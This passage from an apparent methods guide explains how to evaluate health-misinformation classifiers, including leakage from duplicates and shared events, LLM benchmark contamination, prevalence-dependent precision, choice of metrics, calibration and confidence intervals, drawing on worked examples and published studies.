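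Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies need a measure of similarity. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, treated two texts as duplicates if their Jaccard similarity was at least 0.8. In its simplest form, this is the number of distinct words that the texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in either. Take three invented posts:

- A: "Turmeric lowers cholesterol better than statins"
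- B: "Turmeric lowers cholesterol better than statins, share this"
- C: "Curcumin beats statins for high cholesterol"

A and B share 6 of 8 words, so their similarity is 0.75 and a threshold of 0.8 would not flag them as duplicates. A and C share only 2 of 10 words, a similarity of 0.2, although they make nearly the same claim (curcumin is the main active compound in turmeric). Matching A with C requires a program that compares meanings. Sikosana removed only exact copies and acknowledges that reworded copies may still appear in both the training and test sets. It's safer to group posts that make the same claim before splitting the data, then put each group entirely in one set.

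### Splitting by event

Posts about the same event can share a label even when they aren't copies. In Twitter15, 80 tweets report the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 are labeled "true", and 78 contain his name. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) used splits with 67.5% of tweets in the training set and 22.5% in the test set. A random split in those proportions would put about 54 of the Paul Walker tweets in the training set and 18 in the test set, and a classifier could get all 18 right by learning that "Paul Walker" means "true".

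Wu and Hooi tested eight models, including BERT, first with random splits and then with all posts about the same event kept together in either the training or the test set. The datasets had four balanced labels (true, false, unverified and non-rumour), so random guessing would be about 25% accurate.

| Dataset | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, events separated |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74% to 89% | 31% to 43% |
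| Twitter16 | 73% to 90% | 29% to 44% |
| PHEME | 58% to 69% | 37% to 43% |

These models are now old, but the lesson about splits doesn't depend on them. Because rumours recur, a platform that wants to catch new copies of a rumour it has already checked can reasonably use random-split scores, which include familiar events. To judge new rumours, it needs scores from a test on events that were absent from the training data.

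Separating events between training and test data leaves other shortcuts in place. Twitter16 merges tweets from several older collections, some of which supplied tweets with only one label. Wu and Hooi trained a classifier on two numbers per tweet: the count of reposts and comments, and the time span over which they arrived. Even with events separated, it was 56% accurate on Twitter16, better than all eight full models. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, it was 27% accurate, little better than guessing.

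Wu and Hooi's solution was to give the model a summary of each publisher's other posts, which raised accuracy to 62% on Twitter15 and 65% on Twitter16. But they also observed that most publishers in Twitter15 have mainly one label across their posts. If the same accounts appear in both training and test data, some of this gain could come from recognising the account. Splitting the data by publisher would show whether it does.

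### Splitting by date and by publisher

A split by date trains the classifier on older posts and tests it on newer ones, which is how a platform would use it. Lu and Setiawan sorted claims by date, trained on the earliest 80%, and used the next 10% for validation and the last 10% for testing. They also deleted later claims whose fact-check text already appeared in the training set, a sensible precaution because one verdict can cover claims made months apart.

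A split by publisher puts everything from one account or outlet in either the training data or the test data. Misinfo-general, a dataset of 4.2 million news articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022, allows this and five other splits. Verhoeven and colleagues labelled each article reliable or unreliable according to its publisher's rating on Media Bias/Fact Check, a site run by volunteers. They trained a transformer, DeBERTa-v3, with most of its weights frozen. The table gives the model's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect ones.

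| Articles held out of training | Familiar articles | Held-out articles |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| One event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
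| Other questionable publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Unlike the new events in Wu and Hooi, COVID-19 caused no drop in performance, probably because these labels belong to publishers. A tabloid's articles about COVID-19 have much the same tone as its articles about crime, so a model that has learned the tone can still predict the label. The result is therefore not evidence that the model could judge claims about a new disease.

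The model hadn't simply memorised each outlet. Verhoeven's team had masked publishers' references to themselves, and the same kind of model, trained to identify an article's publisher, did badly on all but the largest publishers. The original model may still have learned the style of a type of publisher, which would explain why holding out a whole political side reduced performance more than holding out the least frequent publishers.

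Another of their experiments is directly relevant to datasets like COVID19-FNIR. When they trained on only the most prolific publisher in each rating class, the average drop on unfamiliar publishers grew from 0.1 to 0.5. The training sets still contained hundreds of thousands of articles, so a large number of items doesn't make up for a small number of sources.

The drops in score on this benchmark are more informative than the scores, because articles are longer and more polished than most users' posts, and a publisher's rating is a rough guide to any one article. The researchers read 157 articles drawn from all classes of publisher and considered only 30 likely or almost certain to be non-credible.

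Splitting the data by one criterion, such as date or event, does not remove every shortcut a classifier can learn. A date split can leave posts about the same rumour in both the training and test data, and an event split can leave posts from the same publisher in both. The strictest test uses only posts from after the training period, with no events or publishers that appear in the training data, though a small dataset may not have enough posts left for that.

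### When the model has already read the answers

Researchers decide what a small classifier trains on, but LLM developers train their models on huge collections of web text and rarely publish the full contents. Most fact-checking benchmarks come from articles on the public web, so an LLM's pretraining data may include both the claim and the verdict. This problem is called contamination, and researchers can't remove it by splitting the benchmark differently.

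Verhoeven and colleagues tested two reasoning models from 2025 on a sample of their articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.46 and DeepSeek's model 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the transformer the researchers had trained. The LLMs' written reasoning often drew on prior information about the reliability of particular publishers and people. The researchers therefore suspect that these scores overstate how well the models would do on unfamiliar material.

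Lu and Setiawan distinguish two ways hindsight can enter a test. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or a search may return evidence published after the claim. Their example is the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim in April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, after the lab-leak hypothesis began to attract serious attention. A model tested on the claim today can use material published after April 2020, which moderators did not have when they removed the posts.

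To measure the effect of memory, researchers had the LLM Qwen3-14B classify 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark drawn from fact-checking organisations, without any evidence. They then repeated the test with the names in each claim replaced by placeholders. Accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, but the share of true claims that the model labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. For example, it labelled the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine true with certainty, then labelled it false with equal certainty once the names were removed. Overall accuracy changed little because two-thirds of the claims were false and the model now labelled nearly all claims false.

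Masking can make a claim impossible to check, since nobody can tell whether an unnamed country has developed a vaccine against an unnamed disease. To test whether this alone pushes models towards "false", Lu and Setiawan repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all of the claims. It recognised more true claims after masking, so masking alone doesn't push every model towards "false". But GPT-2-XL is a weak control, because it was less accurate than a program that always answers "false" and had learned little that masking could make unusable. The experiment does show that Qwen3-14B relied on what it had learned about the named people and places, but not whether it had memorised fact-checkers' verdicts or only learned from news reports.

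For the second route, they compared accuracy using only evidence dated before each claim with accuracy using all the evidence in the benchmark. Including the later evidence raised accuracy from 78.2% to 84.4%. Much of this gain came from having any evidence at all, since for 54% of the claims they had found no evidence they could date to before the claim. Where they had earlier evidence, the gain was 3.1 points. A second benchmark, QuanTemp++, showed no significant gain because most of its evidence was already older than the claims.

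Estimates of the total effect of contamination vary with the method. *TripleFact* (2025), a framework for testing LLMs on fake news, puts the inflation in scores at up to 23%. Subtracting 23% from every published score would be wrong, because that figure is a maximum.

### Why a recent claim can still leak

The obvious remedy is to test an LLM on claims published after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. This requires a steady supply of new claims. *VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark that adds them every quarter, reports higher error rates on claims from after the cutoff. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes a test whose evidence all predates the claims. However, only 22 of the claims were published after January 2025, the cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that model may have been trained on most of the others.

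Scores before and after a cutoff are hard to compare because newer claims may also be harder or about different subjects. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) notes that earlier comparisons disagree: one found no abrupt drop at the cutoff, and another found a decline only for true claims. The study instead compares claims from the same three months.

They collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed between October and December 2025, and called the set ClaimReview2025Q4. For each claim, an LLM wrote a fact-checking article from memory, without searching. A second model broke this article and the human fact-checker's article into separate pieces of evidence. A program then paired the pieces so as to make the total similarity as high as possible, and calculated:

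contamination score = total similarity of the matched pairs / number of pieces in the human article

Suppose the human article uses four pieces of evidence, and their best matches from the model's memory have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The score is the average, 2.6 / 4 = 0.65. He and colleagues used one similarity measure based on wording and two based on meaning. A score of 0.65 would pass the 0.6 threshold they set for the measures of meaning, but they counted a claim as potentially contaminated only if it passed the thresholds for all three measures.

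By this standard, between 17% (GPT-5.2) and 29% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) of the claims were potentially contaminated. The Qwen figure is less reliable because the model's cutoff is unknown and its training data may include the end of 2025. For the four models with known cutoffs, the range is 17% to 23%. Human annotators checked 180 of the claims, and the detector's two measures of meaning agreed with them 76% and 82% of the time.

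Claims posted after a model's training cutoff still leak, because new posts often repeat old facts. One claim from November 2025 was that Ronald Reagan signed the law requiring American emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status. He signed it in 1986, and any LLM's training data probably covers it. Other claims are new but can be checked against old facts. For example, Barron Trump's birth year and the minimum age for senators are enough for a model to easily refute a rumour that he was running for the Senate in 2028. Health claims may be especially prone to leakage, since many medical myths have circulated for decades.

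All six models did better on the potentially contaminated claims, even though they could search the web for every claim. The gap in macro-F1 ranged from 2.2 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 11.3 for Gemini 3.0 Flash. It was statistically significant for all models except GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

Contamination raises accuracy on a whole benchmark by less than these gaps, because most claims weren't contaminated. Gemini 3.0 Flash was 74.6% accurate on the 20% of claims that counted as contaminated and 66.8% accurate on the rest, which makes 68.4% overall. Contamination added about 1.6 points to its accuracy. The same calculation gives between 1.0 and 3.2 points for the six models. Some of that increase may have occurred because the contaminated claims were better documented and so easier to research.

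Whether this should count as contamination depends on the classifier's job. He and colleagues want to test how well a system finds evidence about breaking news, so a model that learned the facts in training isn't doing the task they want to measure. A health classifier, however, should have learned that vaccines don't cause autism. Medical knowledge is a problem only if the tester presents the score as evidence of how the system will handle a new disease or treatment. The fairest solution is to report the two groups of claims separately.

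Another way to detect memorised answers is to change the test items. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark with dated sets of evidence, includes versions of its items with different entities, such as people or places. A model that relies on memorised answers should do worse on the altered versions. To simulate contamination, the researchers fine-tuned a model on data in which 30% of the items were test items with their answers. They also audited the altered items and found that 98.5% needed no correction.

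### An audit before testing

Evaluators can look for most of these problems before they trust any score:

1. Make a table of every source against every label. If a source supplies only one label, look for posts with the other label from the same source or a similar one. If there are none, consider leaving the source out.
2. Train a source-only baseline on a random split. It sees the account, the addresses of any links and the collection that each post came from, but none of the text. On the invented dataset of 1,000 posts, where each kind of source supplies only one label, it would be about 100% accurate, so even a near-perfect score from a text classifier would be no evidence that it can judge claims.
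3. Train a keyword-only baseline on the 40 most frequent words and a date-only baseline on the time of posting. Compare both with guessing. There is no agreed pass mark, but Thibault and colleagues flagged CoAID when keywords reached 61% against 50% for guessing.
4. Group exact copies, near-copies and rewordings, and keep each group on one side of the split. Then take a sample of test posts, find the most similar training post for each, and read the pairs.
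5. Report the score on a random split next to the scores on splits by event, date and publisher. A large drop shows which kind of familiarity the classifier depends on.
6. For an LLM, record the exact version, its cutoff and the date of the test. Run it once without search to see which claims it can already answer, and score those separately from the rest.
7. Read at least 25 posts that the classifier got right and 25 that it got wrong, as Thibault and colleagues recommend. They estimate that this check alone would have exposed the unjudgeable claims in most of the datasets they examined.

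## Choosing accuracy measures and reading them

A dataset that passes that audit can still produce a misleading score if false posts are much more common in it than on the platform. Researchers often enrich test sets in this way to save annotators' time. Some measures, but not all, change with the proportion of false posts, so a score from a balanced test set may not reflect how well the classifier will perform in use.

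### Why precision falls when false posts are rare

Recall depends only on the false posts, and specificity only on the rest. Adding true posts to a test set leaves both unchanged, provided the new posts are as easy to judge as the old ones. Precision depends on both groups, because correct flags come from the false posts and wrong flags from the rest.

Prevalence is the share of posts in a stream that are false. Of all posts, the classifier correctly flags prevalence × recall, and it wrongly flags (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

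precision = prevalence × recall / [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, tested LLMs on Reddit posts about cancer. One of them, GPT-4o, had a recall of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.83. With those two rates, a stream of 10,000 posts would give these results:

| Prevalence | False posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
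|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,900 | 850 | 85% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 980 | 1,530 | 39% |
| 2% | 200 | 196 | 1,666 | 11% |

If 2% of posts are false, a moderator would have to open nine or ten flagged posts, on average, to find a false one. Perfect recall would raise precision to only 11%, while raising specificity from 0.83 to 0.98 would lift it to 50%.

### Twenty-one language models on posts about cancer

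Pessianzadeh's team collected 134,213 posts from 24 Reddit communities about breast, lung, colon and prostate cancer. Misinformation was rare, so they used LLMs to choose posts for annotation. Qwen, an open model, labelled every post and flagged 1,813 as possible misinformation. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all flagged 369 of these too. The team sampled 200 of the 369, plus 200 posts that the models had all labelled as free of misinformation. Two experts in cancer care labelled the 400 posts, with a kappa of 0.85, and an experienced oncologist settled their disagreements. In the final labels, 161 posts contained misinformation, 235 did not and 4 were unclear.

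The team then tested 21 LLMs with zero to five labelled examples per class in the prompt. The examples came from a fixed set of ten posts, which left 390 for the test. The published rates imply that 156 of these were misinformation. GPT-5.5 with two examples per class had the highest weighted F1, at 0.896, but the researchers chose GPT-4o with one example (0.891) and Gemini 3.0 Flash with five (0.893) because they cost less and missed fewer misinformation posts. Each caught 153 of the 156. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 40 of the other 234 posts, and Gemini wrongly flagged 39.

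The study appeared in July 2026, but GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and Gemini 3.0 Flash from December 2025, so these scores don't show what the best current models can do. The researchers then ran both classifiers on the 133,813 unannotated posts, and the lesson from that step will stay useful longer than the scores.

GPT-4o flagged 2,933 posts (2.2%) and Gemini flagged 3,680 (2.8%). They agreed on 97.6% of all posts, but mostly because both left nearly all of them unflagged. Of the 4,883 posts that at least one model flagged, both flagged only 1,730 (35%). In the 390-post test set, both flagged 189 of the 196 posts that at least one flagged (about 96%).

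How the researchers chose the test posts probably explains much of this gap. Several LLMs had already agreed on every post in the test set, so it contained few borderline cases. Pessianzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The choice of posts also lowered the measured specificity. At a specificity of 0.83, GPT-4o would have wrongly flagged more than 20,000 posts in the full collection, but it flagged only 2,933. Even if all of those flags were wrong, its specificity would be about 0.98. The experts rejected at least 39 of the 200 test posts that the LLMs had unanimously flagged, and these are probably most of the test posts that GPT-4o wrongly flagged. Such posts are much rarer in the full collection. The precisions of 39% and 11% in the table therefore illustrate the formula and aren't estimates of GPT-4o's precision on Reddit.

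The recall of 0.98 is doubtful too. If each classifier caught 98% of the misinformation in the full collection, at least 96% of it would be among the 1,730 posts that both flagged, so the collection could hold at most about 1,800 misinformation posts. GPT-4o's precision would then be 60% at best, and Gemini's 48%. Either the classifiers missed more than they did in the test, or a large share of their flags were wrong. Labelling a random sample of flagged and unflagged posts would show which. The researchers analysed only the 1,730 posts and warn against reading that number as the true amount of misinformation.

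### A respectable AUC beside a precision of 0.41

An older study tested classifiers on a random sample of posts. For *Using Machine Learning–Based Approaches for the Detection and Classification of Human Papillomavirus*, Du, Preston and colleagues (2021) collected 28,121 Reddit posts from 2007 to 2017 about the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers. They labelled 2,200 random posts by hand and found misinformation in 396 (18%). They then trained five algorithms on 70% of the labelled posts and tested them on 20%.

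The best classifier was a convolutional neural network, which learns to recognise short sequences of words. Its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But at the threshold with the best F1, its precision was only 0.41 and its recall 0.62. Those rates are consistent with a test set of 440 posts in which the network flagged 49 of the 79 misinformation posts and 71 of the other 361. Wrong flags outnumbered correct ones, even though the network left 80% of the other posts unflagged, because there were so many more of those posts.

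Applying the network to the whole collection brought the total classified as misinformation to 7,207 posts. Du and colleagues sorted these posts into topics, which they presented as the main topics of HPV vaccine misinformation. At a precision of 0.41, roughly 4,000 of the posts were not misinformation, so the topics may partly describe ordinary discussion of the vaccine. The researchers do recommend using the classifier only to screen posts for human checking. Much better models have replaced this one, but a model can still have a good AUC and poor precision.

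### Estimating how many posts are false

The 7,207 posts make up 25.6% of the collection, well above the 18% in the hand-labelled sample. Flagged posts are a biased count of false posts, because they include wrong flags and leave out misses. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, sets out a relation between precision, recall, prevalence and the share of posts flagged. Rearranged, it corrects for both errors:

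prevalence = flagged share × precision / recall

Multiplying the share of posts flagged by precision removes the wrongly flagged posts, and dividing by recall adds back the ones the classifier missed. For the HPV posts, this gives 0.2563 × 0.4083 / 0.6202 = 16.9%, close to the 18% found by hand.

The estimate assumes that precision and recall are the same in the stream as in the test. Because precision changes with prevalence, the test set needs about the same prevalence as the stream. The assumption is reasonable for the HPV sample, which was random, though the hand labels had already provided an estimate. The assumption would be unreasonable for the cancer study, where the researchers deliberately raised the share of misinformation to 40%.

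Trends over time need the same caution. Du's team reports that the share of posts classified as misinformation was at least 42% from 2007 to 2009 and between 23% and 34% in later years. Misinformation may have declined, as they suggest, but the share would also fall if the topics changed and the classifier wrongly flagged fewer posts about the new ones.

### Macro-F1, weighted F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

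Many papers combine precision and recall into a single score, and the choice of score matters a lot when false posts are rare. The next table again assumes a recall of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.83.

| Measure | 50% false | 10% false | 2% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Average of recall and specificity | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| F1 for the "false" class | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
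| Macro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

Weighted F1 is the average of each class's F1, weighted by class size. When 98% of posts are not false, it mostly reflects how well the classifier handles those posts. In the last column, weighted F1 is 0.89, similar to the headline scores in the cancer study, even though nine out of ten flags are wrong. Opitz finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

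Macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight, so poor performance on a class lowers the score even if that class is rare. It's a sensible summary when both classes matter and the test set has a realistic mix of posts. It doesn't show which class is weaker, and scores can't be compared fairly across datasets with different prevalence. Researchers also use the name for two different formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, while the other averages precision and recall over the classes and then combines the two averages. The results can differ by up to 0.5. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from recent shared tasks and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their measure. One team in such a task discovered too late that the organisers were using the other macro-F1 formula.

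Reporting precision and recall for each class avoids most of this confusion. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* (Anik, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted F1 of 0.76 for a RoBERTa-large model trained on Reddit posts about COVID-19, flu and HIV. The full results show that the model missed 32% of the misinformation and that its precision for that class was 0.82. These figures imply that about half of the test posts were misinformation, compared with 34% of the human-annotated posts. If the test set had also contained 34% misinformation, the same recall and specificity would have given a precision of about 0.68.

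The average of recall and specificity, called macro recall or balanced accuracy, stays at 0.91 in every column. This makes it useful for comparing datasets with different prevalence, but it does not show how many flags are wrong. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a medical imaging study, makes the same point about software that looks for early cancer, where even a low false-alarm rate can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

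The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. Let TP be the false posts that the classifier flags, FN the false posts it misses, FP the other posts it flags and TN the other posts it leaves alone:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend MCC because it is high only when the classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. The table partly supports them, since MCC falls to 0.29 while accuracy stays above 0.8. But Opitz notes that MCC also changes with prevalence and is harder to interpret than simpler measures. A moderator may not know what a value of 0.29 means. MCC works best for comparing classifiers on the same realistic test set, alongside precision and recall.

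### ROC and precision-recall curves

All of those numbers describe a classifier at one threshold, whereas a curve covers every threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of posts outside the target class that the classifier wrongly flags, and AUC is the area under it. Neither depends on prevalence. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and random guessing gives an area under this curve about equal to the prevalence.

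Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that people misread ROC curves when one class is rare. Wrongly flagging 5% of true posts looks like a tiny error on the curve, but in a stream of 10,000 posts with 100 false ones, it means 495 wrong flags, almost five times the number of false posts. The precision-recall curve shows this problem because it plots precision, the share of flagged posts that are actually false.

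The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is not always a better score than the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) when one class is rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows this and reports finding the opposite claim in 424 papers. Suppose a false post ranks just below a true one, and a developer swaps them. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair sits in the ranking, while AUPRC rises more if the pair is near the top. AUPRC therefore suits a team that can read only the highest-scoring posts. It is much less suitable for a system that must not miss dangerous claims, because the missed posts have low scores.

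Their second objection matters for classifiers that cover several health topics, because a developer who selects models by precision-recall area could improve results on a topic full of rumours while worsening them on one where rumours are rare. The researchers simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positive cases and an initial AUC of about 0.85. They then repeatedly tried small random changes to the ranking and kept whichever most improved the overall precision-recall area. The group with more positive cases improved, while the other group's AUC fell. When they chose changes by AUC instead, both groups improved. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence.

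AUC is therefore better for comparing models before anyone has decided how to use them, and the precision-recall curve is better for judging the top of a moderation queue. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of heart recordings, adds that average precision, a common summary of the precision-recall curve, isn't comparable between datasets with different prevalence. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, argue for dropping AUC altogether. That seems too strong, because MCC needs a threshold and AUC doesn't. But once an operator has picked a threshold, neither AUC nor average precision shows how many posts will be wrongly flagged.

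### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

AUC and the precision-recall curve depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave both unchanged, even though a post that scored 0.9 would now score 0.45. If anyone will read the scores as probabilities, the tester also has to check calibration.

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts posts into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of posts that are false. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of posts in each bin. The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a false post and 0 for any other. Lower is better for both.

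Suppose a classifier gives 50 posts a score of 0.9 and another 50 a score of 0.2. In the first group, 35 posts (70%) are false, and in the second, 10 (20%) are false.

- ECE = 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.2| = 0.10
- Brier score = (35 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.8² + 40 × 0.2²) / 100 = 0.205

Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 would correct the overconfidence. A lazier program could give every post a score of 0.45, the overall share of false posts:

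| Program | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.10 | 0.205 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 replaced by 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 for every post | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |

The last program has a perfect ECE but is useless. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also describes this weakness of ECE. The Brier score can detect this problem because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, it combines a penalty for poor calibration, a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a term that depends only on the base rate. For the original scores, the Brier score is 0.020 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.205. Because of the base-rate term, Brier scores from datasets with different prevalence aren't comparable either.

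LLMs can rank texts well but still give badly wrong probabilities. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-mini ranked texts best of eight models, but its Brier score was 0.438 and it scored 0.466 on a variant of ECE. On yes-or-no outcomes, always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. The study wasn't about health claims and didn't measure any veracity classifier, but its results are a reason to test calibration.

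Simple corrections often improve calibration. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that temperature scaling considerably improved the calibration of E-BART, a fact-checking model. The method divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, which the tester picks using labelled data, before converting them to probabilities. A model corrected on a balanced test set will still overstate the probability of falsehood in a stream where false posts are rare.

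### What a few hundred posts can establish

A second sample of posts from the same source would give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval shows the size of this variation. If testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of them would contain the true rate. For a proportion p measured on n posts, the interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%.

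| Result | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on cancer posts, recall | 153 of 156 | 98% | 94% to 99% |
| GPT-4o on cancer posts, specificity | 194 of 234 | 83% | 78% to 87% |
| HPV classifier, precision | 49 of 120 | 41% | 32% to 50% |
| HPV classifier, recall | 49 of 79 | 62% | 51% to 72% |

An accuracy measure is often calculated from far fewer posts than the test set contains. Only false posts count towards recall, and if 2% of posts are false, a random sample of 1,000 has about 20 of them. If the classifier catches 18 of those 20, its recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 97%.

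Small differences in scores are often noise. *FakeSpotter* (2026), a detector of viral misinformation, has a macro-F1 of 0.788 on 95 short texts and 0.793 on 59 long ones. Accuracy gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in such scores. A classifier that got 75 of 95 texts right would have a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 86%, so the difference is too small to show whether *FakeSpotter* does better on short texts or long ones. Macro-F1 has no equally simple formula for its uncertainty, so testers usually draw thousands of random resamples from the test posts, with replacement, and measure how much the score varies.

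In the cancer study, Gemini's lead over GPT-4o is one post out of 390. The researchers also chose their two classifiers from 126 combinations of model and number of examples, using the same 390 posts on which they based the published scores. Chance usually inflates the best of many noisy scores slightly, so testing on new posts would give a fairer estimate.

Confidence intervals account only for random sampling error. They are calculated as if the posts were independent, which is wrong when a test set contains many copies of one rumour. They also don't account for wrong labels or unrepresentative posts. The interval for GPT-4o's specificity has an upper limit of 87%, yet the full Reddit collection implies a value of about 98% or more. Adding more posts chosen in the same way would not have corrected this error.

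### Results by topic, reach and harm

A single score for all health posts can hide large differences in prevalence between topics. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect of prevalence on precision in finance, where official records could confirm every flag. Their detector looked for economic announcements in the price of stock-index futures, and they ran it on three sets of candidate times. Real announcements made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the sets, and the detector's precision was 100%, 91% and 18%. The precision formula predicted the last figure to within a percentage point. Pooling the three sets gives a precision of 41%, which doesn't describe any of them.

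Health topics probably vary in the same way. In the larger cancer communities, the share of posts that both GPT-4o and Gemini flagged ranged from 0.45% in a colonoscopy forum to 2.18% in a lung cancer forum. If those were the true prevalences, a classifier with a recall and specificity of 0.98 would have a precision of 18% in the first forum and 52% in the second. Its recall and specificity may also differ between topics, so each topic needs its own confusion matrix, which would be based on fewer posts. Splitting the 390 test posts evenly among four cancers would leave about 39 misinformation posts for each.

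Some errors also matter more than others. Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami (2025), in *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout*, warn that a detector can score well by catching political falsehoods while it consistently misses rare but critical medical ones. The same can happen within health. Suppose a test set has 90 false posts about detox teas, each with 1,000 views, and 10 telling people with diabetes to stop taking insulin, each with 50,000 views. The classifier catches 81 of the tea posts and 2 of the insulin posts:

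- Recall by posts = 83 / 100 = 83%
- Recall by views = (81 × 1,000 + 2 × 50,000) / (90 × 1,000 + 10 × 50,000) = 181,000 / 590,000 = 31%

Views are easy to count, but a few viral posts can account for most of them, so recall by views usually has a much wider interval than recall by posts. Harm is harder to measure. The two cancer experts, who agreed closely on what was misinformation, had a kappa of only 0.30 when they rated its risk as low, moderate or high. The best LLM configuration reached a weighted F1 of 0.40 on the same task. Multiplying each error by a numerical harm weight would make these unreliable ratings look precise. A better approach is to have experts identify the posts that could lead someone to refuse or stop an effective treatment, and to report recall on those posts separately, along with how many there are.

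## Testing whether accuracy carries over between health topics

A separate confusion matrix for each topic shows how a classifier performs on labelled topics. Operators also need to know how it will perform on the next topic, because new health rumours often fall outside the topics in the training data. An out-of-topic test estimates this by using a health topic absent from that data. It matters most for the many classifiers built on COVID-19 posts. Sikosana used two COVID-19 datasets and warns that scores on them don't establish how a system would handle later outbreaks or other areas of health.

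### Holding out one topic at a time

Suppose a team has labelled posts about vaccines, cancer and nutrition. It trains a classifier on vaccines and cancer, tests it on nutrition, and repeats this with each of the other topics held out. It also trains a classifier on all three topics to see how well it classifies posts on topics it was trained on. No test post appears in the training data. The results below are invented. Each topic has 400 test posts, and specificity is 90% in every held-out test.

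| Topic tested | False posts | Recall, topic in training | Recall, topic held out | Precision, topic held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 160 | 144 / 160 = 90% | 128 / 160 = 80% | 128 / 152 = 84% |
| Cancer | 80 | 68 / 80 = 85% | 60 / 80 = 75% | 60 / 92 = 65% |
| Nutrition | 40 | 32 / 40 = 80% | 20 / 40 = 50% | 20 / 56 = 36% |

Precision is much lower on cancer than on vaccines, mostly because a smaller share of the cancer posts are false. If 40% of them were false, as in the vaccine set, precision on cancer would be 83%. Nutrition has a more serious problem, because the classifier misses half of the false posts when it hasn't trained on the topic. The 95% confidence interval for recall on nutrition is 35% to 65%, so the team should label more nutrition posts before deciding how bad the problem is.

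Annotators have to use the same definition of "false" across topics. If they label a vaccine post false only when evidence contradicts it, but label a nutrition post false when it lacks evidence, a drop in recall between the two topics may come from the change in definition rather than the change in topic.

Topics also overlap. A post claiming that the HPV vaccine makes women infertile is about vaccines, cancer prevention and reproductive health, so it should stay out of the training data whenever any of the three is held out. The team should choose the classification threshold using only the training topics, because an operator facing a new rumour wouldn't have labelled posts about it to tune on. Holding out a topic also shrinks the training set, so a fair comparison removes the same number of posts at random from the training data of the classifier trained on all topics.

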